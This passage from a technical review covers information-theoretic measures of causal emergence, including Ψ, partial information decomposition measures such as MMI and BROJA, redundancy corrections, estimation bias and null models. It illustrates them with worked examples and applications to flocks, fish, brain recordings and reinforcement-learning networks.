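The self-copying bits show the limits of this reply. Let V be the XOR of the two bits. V never changes, so it carries 1 bit of information about its own future, while neither bit alone carries any. Ψ is therefore 1 bit. A positive Ψ is supposed to guarantee emergence under any PID, but a measure with the independent identity property gives this system an emergence capacity of zero.

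The guarantee fails because it holds only under certain conditions, which Rosas and colleagues list in Appendix B of the preprint and in the supplement to the journal version. The general theory requires that grouped synergy and unique information are never negative, that processing a source can't increase its unique information, and that a source computed from another source adds nothing new to the decomposition. It also requires an upper limit on unique information. As printed in the preprint, this limit is calculated as if the complete state were already known, which would make the unique information of every supervenient feature zero. The limit makes sense only if just a single part, or a group of k parts, is treated as known.

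Ψ needs two further conditions, both used in its proof: synergy must be no smaller than the whole's information minus the sum of the parts', and processing the target must not increase it. For the self-copying bits, these conditions require

Ψ ≤ synergy about the future parity ≤ synergy about the joint future

The table gives the three quantities in bits.

| Measure | Ψ of the parity | Synergy about the future parity | Synergy about the joint future |
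|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BROJA | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 1 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

BROJA breaks the second inequality. Its atoms are non-negative for two sources, and neither bit alone carries information about the future parity, so the full 1 bit of information about the parity must be synergy. Under BROJA, there is no synergy about the joint future, so computing the parity from the joint future increases synergy from 0 to 1 bit. Any other measure with the independent identity property must also break at least one of the two inequalities, because together they would require 1 ≤ 0.

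The shared-exclusions measure violates the first inequality. It allows negative atoms, and it assigns an XOR a redundancy of −0.585 bits. Its synergy is positive, so it and Ψ both indicate that emergence is possible, but Ψ is no longer a lower bound on the amount of emergence.

MMI satisfies both. For two parts, its synergy is the smaller of I(X₁;Y|X₂) and I(X₂;Y|X₁), the information each part adds about the target Y when the other is known. Processing the target can't increase either amount, so it can't increase the synergy.

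Measures with the independent identity property cause problems for the central theorem as well as for Ψ. Applying the 2020 definition directly to the parity requires decomposing the information that three sources, the two bits and V, carry about the joint future. Up to relabelling, this is the system in Rauh's proof. Let r be the redundancy common to all three sources. Since every pair has zero redundancy in total, the equations give each source 1 + r bits of unique information and leave −1 − r bits of synergy.

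Under Williams and Beer's original rules, redundancy can't be negative and can't grow when a source is added, so r is 0. V then has 1 bit of unique information and is emergent by definition. This contradicts the theorem, because the two-bit system has an emergence capacity of zero. The three-source synergy is also −1 bit, which violates the requirement that grouped terms be non-negative. Both grouped terms are non-negative only if r is −1. The definition and the theorem would then agree, but Ψ would still be 1 bit for a feature with no unique information.

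A defender of the independent identity property therefore can't simply keep Rosas's theory and lower its scores, but needs a different theory of emergence, or at least different theorems. Rosas can accurately reply that Ψ works for every PID that satisfies the listed conditions. This still saves researchers from calculating redundancy, but by relying on the guarantee they have already excluded a large group of measures.

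### Choosing synergy directly

The 2020 paper also offers a way to measure synergy without starting from redundancy. Synergy of order 1 is the most information about the future that a feature can provide while being statistically independent of each single part. For synergy of order k, the feature must be independent of every group of k parts. The method, called synergistic disclosure, draws on research into data privacy, where one may want to release a fact about a dataset without revealing any individual entry.

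For the self-copying bits, the parity qualifies and reveals 1 bit about the joint future. No other qualifying feature can reveal more, because a feature that carries no information about the first bit can carry at most 1 bit about the pair. This matches MMI's verdict, but the reason is easier to accept, because synergistic disclosure identifies a specific fact about the future that neither part reveals, while MMI reaches 1 bit by comparing amounts of information. Synergistic disclosure also automatically satisfies the condition on processing the target, since a feature can't reveal more about a processed future than about the original.

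Rosas and colleagues use the same idea to separate the two kinds of emergence. They define causal decoupling as the largest amount of information that a feature of this kind in the present can carry about another in the future. Downward causation is the rest of the synergy. The present and future parities of the self-copying bits share 1 bit, so decoupling is 1 bit and downward causation is zero. They also prove that in a stationary system, one whose statistics don't change over time, every feature of this kind that helps predict its own future is emergent.

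But synergistic disclosure, another candidate, doesn't always agree with MMI. In the AND gate with two random inputs, the best qualifying feature is again the parity of the inputs. When the parity is odd, the output is always 0, and when it is even, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The parity therefore provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the output, a third value for the gate's synergy alongside 0.189 and 0.5. The method also needs a lot of data, and in 2020 it was practical only for relatively small systems.

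### Quantities that every PID shares

A later reply looks for properties of the decomposition that don't depend on the measure. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, define two averages over the atoms, each weighted by the atom's share of the total information. Liardi and colleagues call such quantities Shannon invariants. The average degree of redundancy is the number of single sources that can provide a typical piece of information. The average degree of vulnerability is the number of sources whose individual loss would make that piece unavailable. Both follow from ordinary mutual information:

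average redundancy = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X;Y)

average vulnerability = Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;Y | all other sources) / I(X;Y)

For three identical copies of the target, the averages are 3 and 0, because any one copy is enough, so none is essential. For the XOR of three random bits, they are 0 and 3. The number of terms grows only in proportion to the number of sources, so the method can handle systems far too large for a full PID. Gutknecht and colleagues have applied it to image classifiers and to magnetic recordings of human brain activity.

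These averages can't settle the case of the self-copying bits, because both equal 1 under every measure. Under MMI, half the information is available from two sources and half from none, which averages to one. Under a measure with the independent identity property, all of it is available from exactly one source, which also averages to one. The averages don't depend on the measure because they leave out the detail the measures disagree on.

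They are more useful when synergy outweighs redundancy. If the atoms are non-negative, an average redundancy below 1 shows that there is some synergy, and one below 1/2 shows that synergy makes up more than half of the information. When the target is the future parity, the average is 0, so every measure with non-negative atoms must count the whole bit as synergy. When the target is the joint future, the average is 1 again, and the verdict can again depend on the choice of measure.

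### Do the measures agree in practice?

The best support for hoping that the measures rarely disagree on real data is a result by Adam Barrett, who introduced MMI for Gaussian variables and later coauthored the 2020 paper. He showed that MMI gives the same decomposition as BROJA, Harder's measure, and Williams and Beer's measure for two Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target variable. Liardi and colleagues say that this result made MMI popular.

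The result covers part of Rosas's theory. Under the 2020 conditions, a system has downward causation of order 1 if and only if its parts have synergy about the future of at least one part. In a system of two Gaussian variables, each part's future is a single variable, so Barrett's four measures agree on whether downward causation exists. The result doesn't cover the emergence capacity, because its target is the joint future, which has at least two variables. Causal decoupling also concerns the joint future, and the measures disagree about it in the case of the self-copying bits.

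Most applications also have more than two parts, and BROJA and Harder's measure don't provide a full decomposition in those cases. Whether the measures agree there is an empirical question. Liardi and colleagues compared the measures' mathematical properties and left a systematic comparison on real data to future work.

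## What a positive or negative score shows about a real system

Studies of real systems often rely on Ψ instead of a full decomposition, but neither a positive nor a negative score is easy to interpret. A negative score doesn't rule out an emergent feature in Rosas's sense, and a system can score above zero even if its parts never interact.

### Emergence that Ψ misses

If several parts carry the same information about the feature's future, Ψ subtracts that information once for each part. Suppose ten bits all have the same value, V, which never changes. V carries 1 bit about its own future, and each of the ten bits carries that same 1 bit about V's future, so Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9.

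That system has no emergence, since anyone can read V from a single bit, but the same penalty can hide emergence in other systems. For example, each of the ten parts could have a second, private bit, with the private bits changing at random except that their parity persists. If V consists of the common value and the parity, it carries 2 bits of information about V's future, while each part still carries 1. Ψ is then 2 − 10 = −8, even though the parity is emergent. Rosas and colleagues acknowledged this double-counting in 2020 and called a negative Ψ inconclusive.

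Sas and colleagues correct the problem by adding the redundancy back level by level. They start with the information that all n parts share, which Ψ subtracts n times instead of once. Their first-order correction is

Ψ₁ = Ψ + (n − 1) × Red(X₁, …, Xₙ; V′)

In the example, this adds 9 bits to −8, giving 1 bit, the parity's contribution. The next order corrects for information shared by groups of n − 1 parts, and so on down to pairs. For ten parts, the full correction has 1,013 redundancy terms, so a researcher can stop early to save computation.

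They applied the first-order correction to their reruns of the flocking model and to recordings of real fish. Another team had filmed the fish, six groups of ten ayu (a Japanese sweetfish), from above in a shallow tank. V was the group's centre of mass in both cases.

| Group of ten | Ψ | Ψ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid flock (no avoidance) | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Intermediate flock | 0.63 | 0.777 |
| Fish schools (average of six) | −0.01 | 0.98 |

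The correction changes the result for the rigid flock and the fish, but it requires a redundancy measure, and not needing one was among Ψ's main advantages. Sas and colleagues chose MMI, which assigns the most redundancy that any measure with non-negative atoms can assign. Their corrected scores are therefore upper limits for such measures, and a measure that assigned no redundancy would leave the original scores unchanged. The main reason to prefer the fish's corrected score of 0.98 to the original −0.01 is that the schools look coordinated.

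MMI also makes the full correction much simpler than its 1,013 terms suggest. With two parts, the only redundancy to add back is the smaller of the two individual amounts:

I(V;V′) − I(X₁;V′) − I(X₂;V′) + min[I(X₁;V′), I(X₂;V′)] = I(V;V′) − max[I(X₁;V′), I(X₂;V′)]

The same happens with any number of parts. MMI treats each smaller amount of information as if it lay entirely inside every larger one, so together the parts' individual contributions amount to no more than the largest of them. The fully corrected score is

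I(V;V′) − maxᵢ I(Xᵢ;V′)

A positive score then means only that the feature predicts its own future better than the best single part does. In their appendix, Sas and colleagues equate the full correction with the system's synergy. Under MMI, the two are equal only if V predicts V′ as well as the complete state does. Otherwise, the score is lower than the synergy.

The full correction ranks the rigid flock above the intermediate one, reversing the 2020 pattern. This is probably because the rigid flock's centre of mass predicts itself well, and the formula now subtracts one bird's information instead of ten birds'. Sas and colleagues describe the rigid flock as a case of emergence driven by redundancy and recommend testing more parameter values before drawing a strict conclusion. The reversal weakens the original demonstration, which presented the peak at intermediate avoidance as a sign that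 Ψ gives sensible results.

In the fish, redundancy dropped sharply after the first order. Sas and colleagues suggest that schooling is egalitarian, with all interactions similar. But under MMI, the higher orders depend only on differences between the parts' individual amounts. The drop shows that the fish carried similar amounts of information about the centre of mass, which they could do without carrying the same information or interacting in the same way.

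They also conclude that the fish show no downward causation, because Δ was −1.28 before the first-order correction and −1.10 after it. But a negative Δ is as inconclusive as a negative Ψ, so downward causation remains possible.

### Positive scores without interaction

In *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025) studied a row of random walkers on a line, with springs of adjustable strength between neighbours. The system is simple enough to solve on paper, and V is the walkers' centre of mass. The team included Mediano and Henrik Jensen, two coauthors of the 2020 theory.

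Without the springs, the walkers are completely independent. Suppose that they all start at zero, and that researchers use their positions at step 2 to predict step 3. Two-thirds of the variance in the centre's position at step 3 comes from the first two steps, so I(V;V′) = ½ ln 3 = 0.549 nats. Any one of N walkers accounts for only 1/N of that two-thirds. As N grows, a single walker's information about the centre approaches zero, but the sum over all the walkers approaches 0.333 nats. This gives

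Ψ = 0.549 − 0.333 = 0.216 nats

Γ also approaches zero, so in the limit the centre of mass meets the 2020 criterion for causal decoupling. With only ten walkers, Ψ is already positive at 0.204, and Γ is 0.034.

Adding springs lowers Ψ. The spring forces cancel in the average, so the centre of mass's current position predicts its future position exactly as well as before. But each walker now carries more information about the centre's future, and Ψ subtracts that information. For weak springs of strength γ, the score in this example is about 0.216 − 0.667γ.

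Liardi and colleagues suggest calling the centre of mass "statistically autonomous", because its future depends only on its own past. In their view, a positive Ψ indicates emergent or autonomous behaviour, but its size doesn't measure how much there is. The result is consistent with the 2020 definition, which doesn't refer to interaction. But it means that a positive Ψ for a flock or a brain isn't enough to show that the birds or neurons are acting on one another, though the score is commonly read that way.

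The 2026 correction makes this problem worse. In a large group, a single walker's information about the centre is close to zero, so the full MMI correction adds back 0.333 nats as double-counted information, even though the walkers are independent. This raises the score from 0.216 to about 0.549 nats. Weak springs barely change the corrected score because they leave each walker's information about the centre close to zero.

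A hidden common cause can produce the same pattern as the rigid flock. For example, ten thermometers might sit in a room whose temperature stays constant during each trial but varies between trials. Each reading has a new, independent error with the same variance as the temperature, and all the variables are Gaussian. The average reading carries 0.876 nats of information about the next average, and each thermometer's reading carries 0.303 nats about it. Ψ is −2.16 and the corrected score is +0.57, although the thermometers don't affect one another. The 2020 theory assumes that researchers observe the whole system and that its next state depends only on the present one. In this example the temperature is unobserved, and Rosas and colleagues left the effect of unobserved variables to future work.

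Intervention can help separate interaction from correlation. For two walkers, Liardi and colleagues solved the equations for any spring strength and calculated the synergy about the pair's joint future under MMI. Stronger springs make each walker's movement depend more on the other, but they also make the walkers' positions more similar, which adds redundancy. In the undisturbed system, synergy's share of the total information therefore falls as the springs get stronger. When the team instead started the walkers from a maximum-entropy distribution, an intervention similar to Hoel's, synergy's share rose with spring strength, at least for predictions from step 2 to about step 7.

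From these results, they propose that information measures are more likely to reflect mechanisms when the analysis uses timescales close to the system's own, separates the dynamics from existing correlations, and doesn't mix parts with averages of parts. They don't know how far these conditions apply to other systems, and their results for more than two walkers hold only for weak springs.

### Choosing parts and estimating information

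Every score also depends on how researchers divide the system into parts, as the parity system showed. This is a practical problem in brain recordings, where each scalp electrode picks up a mixture of sources. Rosas and colleagues left open how such mixing affects the emergence capacity. They suggested that a system might have a stronger type of emergence if its capacity stayed above zero under every reasonable division.

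Preparing the data can also change the parts. Before computing Ψ for the flocks, Sas and colleagues converted each bird's position into its distance from the centre of mass and took the change between steps, to remove some of the shared information. The centre's absolute position can't be calculated from these values. If V is that position, it isn't supervenient on these parts, so a positive Ψ doesn't guarantee emergence.

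The number of atoms grows so quickly that studies calculating them often merge many variables into two groups. The decomposition can then find synergy between the groups, but not among the variables within a group.

Short recordings cause further errors, because chance patterns look like information. For Gaussian variables, the usual estimate of mutual information is too high by roughly

(source dimensions × target dimensions) / (2 × number of samples) nats

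This bias makes Ψ too low and synergy under MMI too high. With ten one-dimensional parts and a one-dimensional feature, Ψ adds the bias once and subtracts it ten times. Synergy is too high because the whole has more dimensions than any part and therefore more bias.

The bias in an estimate of synergy can be larger than the real synergy. Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, analysed brain scans of eight people who had each viewed about 9,000 to 10,000 images. They measured the information that the left and right primary visual cortex carried about a later visual area, V4. For V4 in the left hemisphere, the average synergy was 73.4 bits before they corrected for bias and 23.6 bits afterwards. When they shuffled the V4 data to destroy any real relationship, the uncorrected estimate of the information was still 127.2 bits, and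 synergy was the largest component. After correction, every component in the shuffled data averaged within about 1 bit of zero. A biased estimate of synergy would affect the emergence capacity in the same way, although the study didn't measure emergence.

Correcting the bias isn't straightforward, because a formula for the error in the total doesn't specify how to divide that error among the atoms. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, reduced the non-synergistic information by the same fraction as the total. This worked well in their simulations, but they call it a heuristic. Sas and colleagues argue that their correction is easier to estimate because it uses only redundancy between single parts.

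Many of these methods also assume that the variables are jointly Gaussian, which lets researchers calculate information from correlations alone. Venkatesh and colleagues found that this approximation worked well for simulated counts of neural spikes. But it fails for the XOR of two random bits, the standard example of synergy. The output has no correlation with either input, so a Gaussian estimate gives zero information about it even from both inputs together.

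### Comparing systems with null models

Even accurate atoms can mislead researchers who compare two systems. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, showed this with two correlated Gaussian sources and a target equal to half their sum plus noise. They kept the relationship between sources and target fixed and raised the noise variance from 1 to 100. Under MMI, synergy fell from 56% of the total information to 26%, so the system went from mostly synergy to mostly redundancy. Dividing each atom by the total therefore doesn't remove the effect of noise.

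Their remedy compares a system with random systems that carry the same total information:

1. Calculate the system's total information and its atoms.
2. Generate a random system and adjust its noise until its total information matches.
3. Calculate that system's atoms, and repeat with many random systems.
4. Report where the original system's atoms rank among the random ones.

A synergy score of 0.9, for example, means that the system has more synergy than 90% of the random systems.

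They tested the method on magnetic recordings of brain activity from people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin. For each person, they repeatedly chose ten brain regions, split them into two groups, and decomposed the information the groups carried about the regions' joint future. Every part of the decomposition was lower under the drugs than under placebo, because the total information was lower. Dividing each part by the total gave few significant differences and no consistent pattern. Measured against the null models, synergy was higher and redundancy was lower under all three drugs. The drugged brains therefore had less synergy than under placebo, but more than one would expect from their total information.

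Using the null models also made results from different redundancy measures agree more closely. Liardi and colleagues compared the drug effects that MMI and a measure called common change in surprisal gave for each person. For synergy, the correlation between the two measures' results rose from 0.07 to 0.69 for LSD, from 0.22 to 0.74 for ketamine, and from −0.44 to 0.79 for psilocybin. Only the psilocybin increase was statistically significant for synergy, while two of the three increases were significant for redundancy.

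This is some of the best evidence that the choice of measure may matter less in practice than in the two-coin examples, but it comes from one kind of data and a linear model of brain activity. Agreement between two measures also doesn't show that either is correct. The ranking depends on which random systems researchers generate, and Liardi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what a biologically realistic null model of the brain would look like.

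### An example from reinforcement learning

Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, applied ΦID to neural networks that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. They trained networks on six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and recorded 64 internal units at regular intervals during training. They measured emergence as the sum of downward causation and causal decoupling.

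Several of the choices described above affect this score. To avoid decomposing 64 parts, Pigozzi and Levin divided the units into two groups and averaged each group, which discards any synergy among the units within a group. They also transformed each unit's activity to make it approximately Gaussian. About 29% of the units still failed a test for normality, and units that pass individually may not be jointly Gaussian.

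The environment is another unobserved variable. Half of the designs had no memory, so the state of their units could affect the next state only through the network's action and the environment's response. The score for those networks therefore partly reflects how the environment behaves.

Pigozzi and Levin found that, in all six tasks, emergence during the first 20% of training predicted the final reward better than any one of five standard measures, such as entropy and autocorrelation. The five standard measures together did better than emergence in four tasks, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding emergence to them improved predictions in three tasks and didn't worsen predictions in the others. This suggests that the score contains some useful information that the standard measures lack, whether or not it measures emergence accurately. Pigozzi and Levin say their results can't establish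 whether emergence drives learning, and they plan to test this by intervening on emergence.
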